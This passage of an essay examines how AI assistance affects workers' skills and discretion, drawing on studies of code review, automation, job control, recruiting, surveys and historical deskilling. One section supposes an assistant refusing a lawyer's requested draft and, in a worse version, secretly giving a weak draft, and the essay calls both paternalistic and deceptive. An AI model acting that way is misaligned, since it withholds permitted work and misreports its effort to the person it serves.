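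Reading less of the code seems to be common elsewhere too. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that, in the open-source projects it examined, 79% of the merged changes that people wrote with AI received no review or comment from anyone but the contributor. Changes from people with little stake in the code were merged faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen by about half since early 2024. The fall was just as visible in code with no detectable trace of AI, so reviewers may be reading less of everything, although AI probably wrote some of that code too.

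### When the machine is better than its checkers

All of this assumes that human checking is worthwhile. If an AI makes fewer mistakes than its supervisor, the supervisor will mostly add delay and sometimes overrule a correct answer. A meta-analysis of experiments found that people and AI working together often do worse than the better of the two working alone. If the output still needs checking, another machine can do it, as at He's company.

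Gan and Gan's simulation partly supports this objection. It models an organisation in which people and an automated checker both look for errors, and the checker sometimes fails. The organisation pays for just enough human practice and training to minimise its total costs, including the full harm from missed errors.

| Errors caught | With the weakest checker | With the strongest checker |
|---|---|---|
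| While the checker works | 86.8% | 99.3% |
| When it first fails | 75.0% | 21.5% |
| Overall, in the long run | 85.0% | 91.2% |

With the strongest checker, the organisation sensibly stops all routine practice, and its staff are nearly helpless when the checker first goes down. This is Bainbridge's irony, and it arises in the model without anyone being careless or short-sighted. Yet the organisation catches more errors overall, even though its checker is down about a fifth of the time. The numbers are invented, but they show that a weak human backup is not in itself a mistake. The objection holds if all missed errors are equally bad.

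The case for keeping the skill therefore depends on errors being worse, or more frequent, when the machine is failing. This is plausible in many settings. Gan and Gan note that a single change to a system might both disable the checker and introduce new errors. A second machine is also less of a safeguard if it is prone to the same errors as the first, for instance because both rely on the same incorrect reference material. Gan and Gan also raise the possibility of an AI whose errors coincide with interruptions in checking, a pattern that no average failure rate would reveal.

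People can also contribute information that the machine lacks. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2023) found that radiologists performed better when they had contextual information about a case. AI predictions did not improve their performance on average, because the radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. So a person who is less accurate than the machine can still know something useful, but may combine it badly with the machine's predictions. People also lose this advantage once the machine has the same information.

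The objection gets stronger over time. In July, Margondai and colleagues listed novel reasoning puzzles among the tasks where people still have a real advantage. They cited ARC-AGI-2, a test on which leading systems had scored under 5% in 2025. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8% on it, according to the test's organisers, ARC Prize.

### Which jobs still need a human fallback

The need for people who can take over from an automated process depends largely on whether the process can stop safely. Bainbridge thought that a process which can shut down simply and cheaply should do so automatically, in which case nobody needs the skill to rescue it. Some failures unfold within seconds, too fast for even a well-practised person to help. She held that if automatic protection is impossible and the consequences are unacceptable, nobody should build the plant.

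Human fallback matters most between these extremes, where people cannot simply stop but have minutes or hours to act. Airline crews are the clearest case. Others include reactor operators and engineers who maintain hospital or payment systems, where an outage itself causes harm. Singh and colleagues mention Waymo's driverless cars, which call a remote specialist when the road is ambiguous. A car that can wait safely for an answer depends less on that specialist than an aircraft does on its pilot. Aircraft mechanics are a mixed case. An airline can ground a plane until someone finds the fault, so not every hangar needs its own expert, but the industry still needs enough people who can find such faults. There seems to be no need for a human reserve for the basic charts that Epoch AI has handed over to AI.

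Employers also have to consider how long it takes to rebuild a skill. In one of Gan and Gan's examples, staff lose 10% of their ability each period and new training takes four periods to have any effect. To stay above its minimum level of ability throughout, an organisation must start about 37% above it. A plan to retrain people only once the system fails would leave all decisions unprotected until the training took effect.

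Slowing down is sometimes an easier way to improve detection than practising. In the simulation, the organisation with the strongest checker could raise its detection at the start of a failure from 21.5% to 50.6% by letting staff flag 20% of sound work for a closer look instead of 5%.

### Simulators or a different assistant

If an employer needs a fallback, it can leave the assistant as it is and train people separately, or change how they use the assistant every day. Separate practice doesn't slow the AI down. It can also test people, if trainers plant known errors among sound cases and see who finds them unaided. In medicine, simulation with deliberate practice has produced better results than traditional clinical training for some skills. Casner and colleagues thought that simulators on ordinary computers might be enough to maintain pilots' navigation and diagnostic skills.

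Bainbridge's first suggestion was to let operators run the plant by hand for a short period in every shift. "If this suggestion is laughable", she added, "then simulator practice must be provided." She knew that nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general strategies for unfamiliar problems. Simulator practice also cannot keep operators up to date on the current state of their own plant.

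That last limit matters more in software than in flying. A Boeing 747 handles much the same from one month to the next, but a program that receives three times as many changes as before may be unfamiliar to its own engineers within three months. Reviewing a regular share of real changes without AI would probably help them more than any exercise.

Changing the assistant itself is harder to justify on safety grounds alone. Bainbridge noted that if people must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer must use methods and a speed that they can follow, even where that is less efficient. The lost efficiency could be worthwhile for someone who approves an AI's work all day, but it is a large sacrifice to prepare for an emergency once in ten years. Making the assistant err on purpose would be worse, because its users would stop trusting it. *Verification Learning Theory* suggests that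 deliberate errors are unnecessary, since people should learn the same from a genuine check whatever prompted it. An employer could instead ask reviewers to commit to a view before they see the AI's, or to handle a minimum number of cases alone. Singh and colleagues report that some institutions already have such rules.

Workers may want hands-on practice more than their employers want them to have it. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift to stop the operators from switching the process to manual.

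## The case that discretion is owed to workers themselves

Bainbridge's night-shift operators may have wanted practice, or they may have preferred running the plant to watching it. An employer who cares only about output and safety has no reason to respect that preference if the computer runs the plant better. Some philosophers, psychologists and researchers who study work think employers owe workers discretion even then, for the workers' own sake. They give quite different reasons, so one may accept a system that another would condemn.

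### Braverman on planning and doing

Harry Braverman was a coppersmith, pipefitter and steelworker before he became a publisher. His *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) is a Marxist account of how managers separate the planning of work ("conception") from its execution. His main example was Frederick Winslow Taylor, the American engineer who developed "scientific management" from the 1880s.

In Taylor's day, a machinist started with a drawing and decided for himself how to cut the metal. Taylor counted twelve variables in turning a piece on a lathe, including the hardness of the metal, the depth of the cut and the speed of the machine. He ran between 30,000 and 50,000 tests over 26 years and reduced the results to a slide rule that gave the best combination. His machinists then had to follow instructions based on the slide rule instead of their own experience. Under Taylor's system, managers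 collect what the workers know, move the thinking to a planning department, and tell each worker at least a day ahead what to do, how to do it and how long to take.

Braverman thought managers did this for control and for cheaper labor. Workers who understand a job better than their boss can set their own pace. Taylor also wrote that his system would reach its full potential only when men "of smaller calibre and attainments" ran almost all the machines, because they would cost less.

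For Braverman, human work differs from an animal's because people can have the result in mind before they start. Someone who carries out another person's plan without knowing the reasons for it has lost that part of the work, however good the pay. Workers also lost knowledge. Braverman complained that by the 1970s people called a job skilled if it took a few weeks to learn, while a craft apprenticeship had usually lasted four to seven years. Critics have accused him of nostalgia for craft work. Jacobin's *A Half-Century of Harry Braverman’s Labor and Monopoly Capital* (2025) points out that he had already answered this charge in his introduction. He wanted workers to learn enough engineering to design and run modern production themselves, and did not propose a return to the workshop.

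How widely employers followed Taylor's recommendations is a question for historical data, but Braverman's account describes well what a manager could do with AI. The Automator hard hat works like Taylor's instruction card, giving instructions one movement at a time. Braverman also expected managers to divide mental work in the same way. An AI assistant that drafts the plan and leaves an employee to approve it would be an example.

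His theory applies less to a self-employed translator who accepts a machine's draft because it is good. She has no manager who wants to control her or pay her less, but she too may end up doing little of the thinking. Anyone who regards that as a loss needs a reason that doesn't depend on an employer's motives.

### Freedom, psychological needs and practical wisdom

The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, in *Private Government* (2017), compares a company to a government. Managers give orders and punish people who disobey, and most American employees have no vote and little right of appeal. She accepts that firms need managers and that workers must sometimes take orders. She objects to arbitrary power, meaning power that people can use without answering to those under it. On this view, an employer wrongs its staff by imposing an AI system that they can neither discuss nor challenge. A fairly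 restrictive system could be acceptable if the staff had a real say in adopting it.

Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed, holds that people need autonomy, competence and connection with others to be well and motivated. Autonomy here means acting willingly, for reasons one accepts. A nurse who follows a checklist because she is convinced it saves lives is autonomous in this sense, even though the checklist leaves her little discretion. The theory is therefore a good reason to explain instructions and give people work they can do well, but a weaker reason to oppose an assistant that makes most of the decisions while its users feel capable and free.

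In the *Academy of Management Review* (August 2026), Lindebaum and three colleagues examine what people learn by making decisions. The University of Bath's *AI could undermine managers' judgement unless used carefully* (2026) summarises their article. They use Aristotle's word phronesis, or practical wisdom, for the judgment that managers acquire through experience, reflection and dealing with people. In their model, a manager under intense time pressure uses AI as a shortcut. She stops asking questions and seeking other views, so she learns less from each problem and depends more on the AI for the next one. But a manager who knows she will have to justify her decision may use AI to challenge her assumptions. AI often explains its answers badly, and she can develop her judgment by working out the missing reasons herself.

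This is a theoretical model without experimental evidence, but it is plausible. If a manager dismisses someone on an AI's advice and the decision turns out badly, she may learn that the advice was poor without learning what she had overlooked.

Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, make the stronger claim that machines cannot have this kind of judgment. Their examples are military. A targeting system, for instance, might correctly identify enemy soldiers whom an army may legally attack but miss a moral reason to hold back. Wood and Rebera argue that nobody can reduce such judgment to rules, because otherwise somebody would probably have programmed it already. But that reasoning applies better to older software than to AI that learns from examples. The case for workers' discretion doesn't depend on this claim, because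 people would not acquire judgment by letting a machine decide, even if the machine's judgment were excellent.

### Job control and heart disease

Another argument for discretion is that people without it get ill. Robert Karasek proposed in the late 1970s that work is most harmful when it combines high demands with low control, which researchers call job strain. "Control" in his model includes the chance to use one's skills as well as the authority to make decisions, so it is broader than discretion.

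The best-known evidence comes from Whitehall II, a long-running study of about 10,000 British civil servants. In 1997, Bosma, Marmot and colleagues compared participants who had reported low job control on two occasions three years apart with those who had reported high control both times. The low-control group's odds of newly reported heart disease were 1.93 times as high. The researchers adjusted for employment grade and a general tendency to see things negatively. But the outcome included self-reported chest pain, and people who feel unwell may also describe their jobs more negatively.

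*The demands–control–support work stress model and risk of ischemic heart disease* (Bonde, Skaaby and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 26 studies of medically verified heart disease and found much smaller differences.

| Comparison | Studies | Extra risk of heart disease | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low job control | 20 | 10% | 3% to 18% |
| Job strain, all studies | 21 | 14% | 6% to 23% |
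| Job strain, by workers' own accounts | 13 | 18% | 6% to 32% |
| Job strain, by typical conditions in the occupation | 7 | 6% | -1% to 13% |

If 50 in every 1,000 workers with high control developed heart disease, an extra risk of 10% would mean 55 in every 1,000 with low control. The main reason for doubt is that most of the extra risk disappears when researchers give each worker the typical score for their occupation instead of asking them about their own job (last two rows). Unhealthy or unhappy people could be describing their jobs as worse than they are, occupational averages could be hiding real differences between people with the same job title, or both.

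Education may also explain the link between job strain and heart disease. In *Persistent and changing job strain and risk of coronary heart disease*, Rugulies, Framke and colleagues (2020) followed 1.6 million Danish employees and found a higher risk among those with job strain at the start. According to Bonde and colleagues, however, the higher risk disappeared once the analysis took account of education. The risk also did not consistently rise with more years of strain.

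It is also unclear whether control matters as much as demands. In *Job Strain, Job Insecurity, and Incident Cardiovascular Disease* (Slopen, Glynn and colleagues, 2012), a study of 22,086 women, those with high demands had 38% more heart attacks, strokes and similar events than those with low demands and high control. The figure was the same whether the women with high demands had low or high control. Under Karasek's model, high demands and low control should also do extra harm in combination. Three studies, including Whitehall II, tested this directly, and none found a significant effect.

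Bonde and colleagues conclude that the evidence neither establishes nor rules out that job strain causes heart disease, and that any true effect is probably small. Nobody has completed a large workplace trial that could settle the question. Defenders of discretion would therefore be unwise to rest their case on heart disease.

### Recruiters who felt in control

Workers may not know how much discretion they have, though arguments about their freedom and wellbeing often assume that they do. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 American recruiters who had used generative AI in hiring. Nearly all felt that they alone made the decisions and that AI did only low-level tasks. Yet AI often wrote the job description, the interview questions and the rubric for scoring candidates, and then summarised the interviews.

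One director of recruitment said his company did not use AI for any "real decisions in hiring". He also described how Google's Gemini transcribed his conversations with hiring managers, picked out the themes and produced questions and rubrics that needed little further work. His team once used a rubric that nobody had checked properly, and its seventh item, which should not have been there, distorted the ranking of candidates. Another recruiter said she could "almost blindly" send the 15% of applicants whom an AI agent had approved on to an interview. She still felt in control, because she was responsible and the bot did only what she told it to.

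Suppose 200 people apply for a job and an agent like hers approves 30. She may choose freely among the 30, and that is the decision she remembers making. If she never looks at the other 170, the agent has in effect rejected them. She has the authority to overrule the agent, but she cannot use it for applicants she never sees. People can feel they have more discretion than they do because they notice the choice in front of them and not the earlier choices that determined their options.

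However, workers can delegate tasks without losing discretion. Recruiters have long relied on junior colleagues to sort applications. A recruiter who sets an AI filter's criteria herself, samples the applications it rejects and can switch it off is using her discretion to save time. If she doesn't know the criteria, or if her targets leave no time for checking, she has much less discretion than she thinks.

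The interviews cannot show how often this happens. Surati and colleagues spoke only to people who used AI, and relied on their recollections. They did not observe any hiring or compare decisions made with and without AI, so they inferred AI's influence from the recruiters' descriptions. But the descriptions are specific, and several contradict the same recruiter's claim to be in full control.

Some of the recruiters no longer trusted résumés that applicants might have written with AI, so they tried to regain control by relying on "gut instinct" and on whether someone seemed to fit the company's culture. One admitted that this left a lot of room for her own bias. More discretion for recruiters can be bad for applicants, and an argument that considers only what employers owe workers leaves this out.

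### What workers say they want

If employers owe discretion to workers, it matters whether workers want it. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) asked 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations about 844 computer-based tasks. The workers rated from 1 to 5 how much they would like AI to do each task completely. The average rating was above the midpoint for 46.1% of tasks, even though the researchers had first asked workers to think about job loss and how much they enjoyed the work. The most common reason for wanting automation was to free up time for more valuable work. In arts, design and media, workers felt positive about automating only 17.1% of tasks.

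Shao and colleagues also introduced the Human Agency Scale, which describes how far a task should involve a person.

| Level | The person's part in the task |
|---|---|
| H1 | None, because the AI handles everything |
| H2 | A little input, so that the AI performs at its best |
| H3 | An equal partner, and the two do better together than either alone |
| H4 | Input that the AI needs to complete the task |
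| H5 | Continuous involvement, without which the AI cannot function |

In 47 of the 104 occupations, workers chose H3 more often than any other level. Only editors mostly chose H5. Shao and colleagues also had 52 AI experts rate how much human involvement each task required. Workers chose a higher level than the experts for 47.5% of tasks, the same level for 26.9%, and a lower level for about a quarter.

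Shao and colleagues interpret these figures as the level of agency that workers desire. But the survey asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively". Someone who thinks AI is unreliable will choose a high level even if she would be glad to stop doing the task herself. Workers may also have chosen higher levels than the experts partly because they knew less about what AI could do.

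The scale also measures involvement, which is different from discretion. The Automator hard hat could do nothing without its wearer, so it would score H5 on the wording above, although the wearer decides nothing. The survey covered only computer work, but software that tells a clerk which boxes to fill in would raise the same problem. An H2 system might leave its user a lot of discretion if the little input it needed was her choice of goal.

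The spoken interviews are more direct evidence, because they let workers raise their own concerns. When asked how they imagined using AI in their daily work, 28% expressed fear or other negative feelings. Of these, 45% doubted that AI was accurate or reliable, 23% feared losing their jobs, and 16.3% mentioned a lack of human qualities, which included the wish to keep control of creative work and decisions. So fewer than 5% of all participants raised anything like discretion as a main concern. The others may still be unwilling to give it up, since people may not think to mention something they still have.

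These answers all date from January to May 2025, when AI could do far less office work than it can now. They suggest that most workers want to hand over some tasks and keep others, particularly the ones they enjoy. That preference fits poorly with any rule that would make people do every task themselves, but it is compatible with a right to choose which ones to hand over.

### Trading discretion for pay

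Many people would accept less discretion for higher pay or an easier day, and it seems paternalistic to stop them. Braverman himself describes a famous example at the Ford Motor Company. All-round mechanics built Ford's early cars. The company then moved to an assembly line, where each worker repeated a few simple operations. Within three months of the line for final assembly opening in January 1914, assembling a Model T took a tenth of the time it had before.

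Ford's workers hated the new system. Staff turnover reached 380% in 1913, and late that year the company had to hire 963 people to add 100. Other jobs nearby paid just as much and were less mechanised. Early in 1914, Ford announced a wage of $5 a day, more than twice the previous maximum of $2.34. Some workers got less than the announcement implied, but the raise was large enough to solve the problem for the time being. The obvious interpretation is that workers were willing to give up their discretion for higher wages, and that Ford raised wages enough to persuade them.

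Ford's cost advantage then forced other car makers to adopt the assembly line too, so workers in the industry could no longer compare two kinds of work and leave the one they disliked, as the men of 1913 had done. Braverman therefore treats later workers' acceptance of the assembly line as much weaker evidence that they thought the bargain a good one.

An individual worker has even less influence over the design of an AI system. She can ask for a raise, but an employer normally buys one system for a whole department and won't have it rebuilt for her. Several of the recruiters in Surati and colleagues' study described pressure to use AI. One recruiter's company had made greater use of AI a goal for every department, and another recruiter said her company was asking staff to use it. Some had noticed colleagues closing cases faster with AI, so working without it could make them look slow even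 if nobody had ordered them to use it.

This is a good reason to let workers negotiate over such systems as a group, and some countries give them a legal right to be consulted. But it doesn't follow that they would choose more discretion. Suppose a company's recruiters voted to let AI write all their rubrics in return for a 10% raise. Anderson would have little to object to, provided they could later change their minds, though Braverman would presumably still call the work degraded.

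## The case for letting skills go where machines do better

Other people besides workers have an interest in how a job gets done. A patient who goes for a cancer screening wants the best chance of catching any cancer, and her doctor's years of practice matter to her only if they improve that chance. If a mechanic traces a fault by hand to stay in practice, the plane stays on the ground longer and somebody pays for the delay. People who reason this way regard a skill as a means to an end, and think workers should usually give it up once a machine serves that end better.

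In *The Age of De-Skilling*, the philosopher Appiah (2025) applies this reasoning to colonoscopy, in which doctors search the bowel for growths called polyps. In one contested study, doctors used to AI assistance detected growths in fewer patients when they worked without it, a drop of six percentage points. But in data from 24,000 patients, AI raised overall detection by roughly 20%, and Appiah thinks doctors would be irresponsible to refuse the help out of pride.

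A rough calculation supports him. Suppose a doctor finds growths in 25 of every 100 patients before using AI. With AI she finds them in 30, but once she relies on it, she finds them in only 19 when it is unavailable. Her patients as a group still do better if the AI is available for more than about 55% of procedures, which hospital software should be able to manage. But the size of the benefit is less certain. Margondai and colleagues cite a randomised trial that found no improvement in detection from this type of AI. If that holds in some hospitals, doctors there lose practice without any benefit to their patients.

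### Skills that nobody misses

Autor lists shoeing horses, typesetting and fur-trapping among the skills that once paid well. Appiah gives the example of Model T owners, who had to patch tyres and set the ignition timing by ear. Hardly anyone wants these skills back, and Appiah considers most such losses benign in the long view.

In *No, AI won't deskill students*, the blogger carlolc considers two cases. If an AI is bad at a task, people who rely on it will hand in bad work, and wanting to avoid that will push them to learn the skill. If the AI is reliably good at the task, they no longer need the skill. Carlolc admits that someone might still need a skill and find out too late to learn it, but blames this on teachers who accept fluent, empty work. Many employers are in the same position as those teachers. A manager who can't tell sound code from code that only looks sound gives a junior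 programmer no reason to learn the difference until something breaks.

Surgery is a more serious test of the argument than horseshoes. In Tanner (2026), *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?*, Nabil Chehade, a surgeon who is now an executive at the MetroHealth System, recalled worrying that younger colleagues trained in keyhole and robotic surgery wouldn't know how to open the abdomen and fix a complication. Fifteen or twenty years later, he said, the technology had improved so much that surgeons could handle many of those complications without opening the patient up.

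This is one man's memory of a change that turned out well. During those years, hospitals presumably still employed older surgeons who could open an abdomen, so patients may have been able to rely on the old skill until the technology improved. If the technology had stalled, the loss of that skill would have been hard to reverse. Surgeons learn to operate from other surgeons, and once the last practised ones have retired, it could take a generation to train replacements. The US Naval Academy brought back basic celestial navigation after years of neglect because it feared that an enemy might jam GPS, but that skill is probably easier to recover than surgery, since a sailor can learn much of it from almanacs and textbooks.

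### The calculator precedent

Margondai and colleagues summarise two meta-analyses as showing that calculators improved students' computation and problem-solving. Hembree and Dessart (1986) covered 79 studies and Ellington (2003) covered 54. Critics in the 1970s had warned that pocket calculators would ruin pupils' arithmetic.

Hembree and Dessart examined pupils who used calculators but still learned arithmetic by hand in ordinary mathematics lessons. Average pupils' pencil-and-paper skills improved in every grade except the fourth (ages nine to ten), where sustained calculator use seemed to set back basic skills. Ellington found clear gains when pupils could also use the calculator in the test. When they couldn't, the results were mixed, though the calculator did not hold them back. The evidence on unaided performance therefore ranges from no harm to a modest gain. Richard Smith and Arafat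 Kabir of Johns Hopkins University write in Work Shift that mental arithmetic suffered significantly where schools introduced calculators before pupils had learned the basics.

In *Ascertaining Learning*, a paper on university mathematics, Osano (2026) argues that calculators were safe because students learned the basics first and the calculator could do only a small part of the work. An engineering student with a calculator still has to decide which forces act on a beam and which formula applies. An AI can do all of that and write the explanation too, so the tool's limits no longer force her to learn the rest. Calculators are also reliable at what they do, whereas an AI can make mistakes in fluent prose that a beginner has no basis for doubting. Osano accepts that these differences don't prove AI will do harm, only that the history of calculators can't show whether it will.

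Some early evidence suggests that the difference matters. *Distinguishing performance gains from learning when using generative AI* (2026) describes a study in which undergraduates gave better feedback on one another's work with AI help, but the improvement shrank once they no longer had it.

Carlolc replies that judging work and producing it are separate skills. A good editor can explain what is wrong with a novel she could never have written. Producing work is one way to learn to judge it, but people can also learn by judging a machine's work and having someone correct them when they judge badly. This seems right about editors, who read many books and argue about them. But many jobs don't provide that correction. The doctor in de Véricourt and Gurkan's model never learns whether she was right about the patients she didn't biopsy. Some work is also harder to check. Anyone can test the solution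 to an equation by substituting it back in, but checking a model of an epidemic takes much of the knowledge needed to build one.

### When the person makes the result worse

If a machine does better alone than with a person's help, keeping the person involved gives patients and customers worse results. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone.

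In one group of experiments, people trying to spot fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%. Together they were right 69% of the time, because people sometimes overruled the AI when it was right. In classifying photographs of birds, people scored 81% and the AI 73%, and together they reached 90%. Across the whole collection of experiments, people and AI together did better than either alone when people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better.

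Most of those experiments tested simple classifiers rather than the language models people use now, so their results describe older technology. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the review in October for generative AI only, using AI agents to find and read the papers. The table gives the differences in standard deviations, so 0.5 means half the typical spread of scores.

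| | 2024 analysis | October 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Type of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Combination compared with people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
| Combination compared with the better of the two | -0.23 | -0.35 |
| Variation beyond chance, second comparison (I²) | 97.7% | 93.8% |

The last row means that nearly all of the variation between results reflects real differences between the experiments rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace. In the newer analysis, the second comparison uses only 54 experiments, and removing the outliers shrinks the gap from -0.35 to -0.20. The analysis also includes only peer-reviewed papers and doesn't separate older models from newer ones, so it can't show how people would do with the models of late 2026. Teams did better when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although Vaccaro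 and colleagues treat that as an idea to test in further experiments.

In some tests, language models have done better than doctors. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76% and those without it 74%, a difference that could easily be chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. Tanner reports that o1-preview, an OpenAI model that is now well out of date, matched or beat doctors in a series of diagnostic tests, including emergency cases.

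These results are a good reason to stop assuming that a doctor's final say always protects the patient. They are a weaker reason to let doctors lose their diagnostic skill, because in a written case somebody has already examined the patient and decided what to record. The bird photographs also show what a skilled person can add while people still outperform the machine, though we shouldn't count on that lasting long. All these experiments measured performance only at the time, so, as Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge, they cannot show how working with AI affects a person's skill over the following years.

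### A wider gate and a lower wage

Many people who need an expert can't get one. *A Multiagent Large Language Model Framework for Emergency Treatment Recommendation* tested AI support for doctors choosing stroke treatments. With it, doctors who were not stroke specialists improved from 60% correct decisions to about 85%, and junior specialists improved from 67% to 83%. Expert specialists did not improve significantly. Someone who has a stroke near a small hospital can't wait for the doctor on duty to complete a specialist's training, but benefits a great deal if that doctor can use such a tool.

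Easier tools also open jobs to more people. Appiah retells the sociologist Richard Sennett's account of a Boston bakery. In the 1970s, its bakers were Greek men who judged the bread by smell and sight, burned their arms on the ovens and strained their backs. By the 1990s, a mixed group of men and women ran the ovens from a screen. They earned lower wages and knew they weren't really bakers.

The change at the bakery mostly benefited different people from the ones it hurt. The newcomers got jobs, but a man who had spent twenty years learning to judge a loaf could no longer earn anything from that knowledge. Matt Beane, who studies technology and work at the University of California, Santa Barbara, told Communications of the ACM that when tasks disappeared in the past, people whose jobs centred on them found fewer openings and usually lower pay. Defenders of letting skills go can answer that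 compensating those people is better than keeping everyone else out of the bakery. That is a good answer if somebody does compensate them, but a total gain large enough to cover the compensation doesn't oblige the bakery's owner to pay it.

### Can anyone predict what will help workers?

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank that favors free markets, opposes any government attempt to steer AI towards designs that help workers. Its paper *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026) takes up Gans's objection to the definition and adds a historical argument. Spreadsheets looked like a threat to accountants but led to new careers in financial analysis. GPS replaced map-reading and made delivery apps possible. Railroads put canal boatmen out of work but created jobs in running large companies. On this argument, a government that had tried to protect any of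 the older jobs would have protected the wrong thing, because it could not have imagined the new ones.

AEI also argues that officials know less about a technology than the businesses that use it, and that they should identify a market failure before they intervene. The failure was obvious with pollution, because companies did not pay for the damage they caused. AEI sees no market failure as clear in AI, and wants government to fund education and training, keep markets competitive and strengthen the safety net.

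This is a strong objection to a ministry that picks designs based on the jobs they will create. But AEI is also making a forecast when it expects higher productivity to eventually raise wages. Drivers' relative earnings fell as ride-hailing spread, so GPS is an odd example of a technology that turned out well for workers.

Uncertainty is also a reason to be careful about abandoning skills. About ten years ago, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted AI would soon displace radiologists. Theo Zanos, who leads health AI research at the hospital group Northwell Health, said at the event Tanner covered that the shortage of radiologists is now worse than ever. If hospitals had trusted the prediction and stopped training radiologists, patients would be waiting even longer for their scans. When nobody can predict which skills people will need, it makes sense to keep some of those that take longest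 to rebuild. An employer also doesn't need a labor market forecast to test whether its staff can still do a task without AI.

### An assistant that holds back

Suppose a lawyer with a contract due at five o'clock asks her AI assistant to draft it, and the assistant, designed to keep lawyers in practice, asks her to try the first clause herself. She is an adult who knows her own deadlines, her client is paying for the hour, and she may have drafted a thousand such clauses already. Refusing her a draft for her own good is paternalistic. If the assistant gave her a deliberately weak draft and let her think it was its best, it would also be deceiving her. Workers in Shao and colleagues' survey wanted to hand over many of their tasks, and carlolc would put the burden of proof on anyone who wants workers to keep a skill.

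The charge of paternalism is weaker when workers practice for someone else's benefit. Airlines make pilots train in simulators mainly for the passengers' sake, and few people would call that paternalistic. The charge doesn't apply when a trainee asks for hints instead of answers, or when a firm's lawyers have agreed to draft one contract a month without AI. Beginners are a harder case because they can't yet tell what they would have learned by trying the work themselves. Carlolc would also protect some early stages of learning, because certain habits form most easily then, and a student who hands everything to a machine from the start may never form them.

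Workers may not have chosen to give up the skill either. Belshaw's *On deskilling, mis-skilling, and never-skilling* (2026) accepts that losing a skill can be good but asks who gets to decide that it has lost its value. If the law firm sets a quota of contracts that nobody could meet without AI, the partners have decided for the lawyer, and they keep most of the savings. Anyone who objects to an assistant that overrides her wishes should object to the quota as well.

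### Where this view is strongest

Appiah knows a neuroscientist who uses language models to draft the routine parts of his grant proposals and doesn't mind if he gets worse at writing them. He seems to have little reason to mind, because the AI does this work well and he knows the science, so he can catch its mistakes. A mistake he misses might lose him a grant but won't injure anyone. If the AI were unavailable for a week, he could wait or write the proposal himself, more slowly. He also chose to use the AI himself, and he spends the hours he saves on his own research.

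The case for letting a skill go weakens as these conditions fail. The doctor in the small hospital should use AI because she treats stroke patients better with it, but if it goes down, her patients can't wait until it is working again. She doesn't need a specialist's skill if she can reach a specialist by phone. Appiah argues more generally that such reserve skills only have to exist somewhere in the system. The small hospital can therefore let the skill go as long as other hospitals keep enough specialists in practice and keep training new ones, even though those specialists gain little from the AI.

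Appiah would not extend this argument to judgment, imagination or empathy, which he regards as part of being human rather than as means to something else. For other skills, the argument is strongest when the machine has proved reliable in actual work, the people who lose the skill have agreed to the change or received something in return, and someone could relearn the skill before its absence did serious harm.

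## What past automation did to workers' skills

Appiah cites skills that nobody misses, and Braverman cites machinists who lost nearly all control over how they worked. Each chose examples that suit his argument, so their examples don't show what automation usually does to skill. Broader evidence goes back to the nineteenth century, but almost all of it concerns job deskilling. Governments recorded which jobs people held, and occasionally how they did them, but nobody tested whether former shoemakers could still make shoes. Findings also depend on whether a study covers one trade, all of manufacturing or a whole economy.

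### Shoes by hand and by machine

In the early 1890s, the US Congress ordered the Commissioner of Labor, Carroll Wright, to compare production by hand with production by machine. His agents visited factories with the most modern machinery and chose precisely defined products, such as 100 pairs of men's medium-grade calfskin lace-up shoes. For each product, they listed every operation, who performed it and how long it took. They also looked for somebody who still made the same product by hand. Often nobody did, so they tracked down people who remembered how. One set of figures went back to 1813.

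Wright published the results in 1899 as the Hand and Machine Labor study. Atack, Margo and Rhode used it in *De-skilling* to examine 550 manufactured products. Wright's staff had already matched hand operations with their factory equivalents, such as cutting out a shoe's sock linings by hand and cutting them out in a factory. Atack and colleagues had 4,398 of these matches. About three-quarters paired one hand operation with one factory operation, and most of the others linked one hand operation to several smaller factory operations.

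To measure skill, they sorted 1,703 occupational titles into white-collar workers, skilled blue-collar workers, semi-skilled operatives and common laborers. Skilled blue-collar work required long training or an apprenticeship, plus some judgment and dexterity, while operatives needed little or no training. They counted an operation as deskilled if operatives and laborers did a larger share of the work in the factory than when it was done by hand.

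By that measure, the factories deskilled about 36% of operations. Skilled workers' share of the work in the average operation fell from 44% by hand to 13% in the factory. Deskilling was usually complete, with less skilled workers taking over entirely from skilled ones in 30% of operations.

Steam-powered machinery cannot have been the only reason less skilled workers replaced skilled ones. Only 55% of the factory operations used powered machines, and less skilled workers completely replaced skilled ones in 25% of the operations without power, compared with 34% of those with it.

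Factory owners decided which operations to mechanise, and they may have chosen ones that differed in other ways too. Atack and colleagues therefore needed an instrumental variable, something that affected whether an owner could use a machine but didn't depend on his choice. They used the wording of Wright's report, where most descriptions of hand work start with a word such as "cutting" or "marking". A team member who knew the history of technology sorted these words, without looking at the survey, by whether anyone in the late nineteenth century could have mechanised the activity. Cutting, sewing and stitching went into the mechanisable group, and overseeing, marking and finishing into the other. Operations in the mechanisable group were about 32 percentage points more likely to use powered machinery, and the researchers estimated the effect of machinery from that difference alone.

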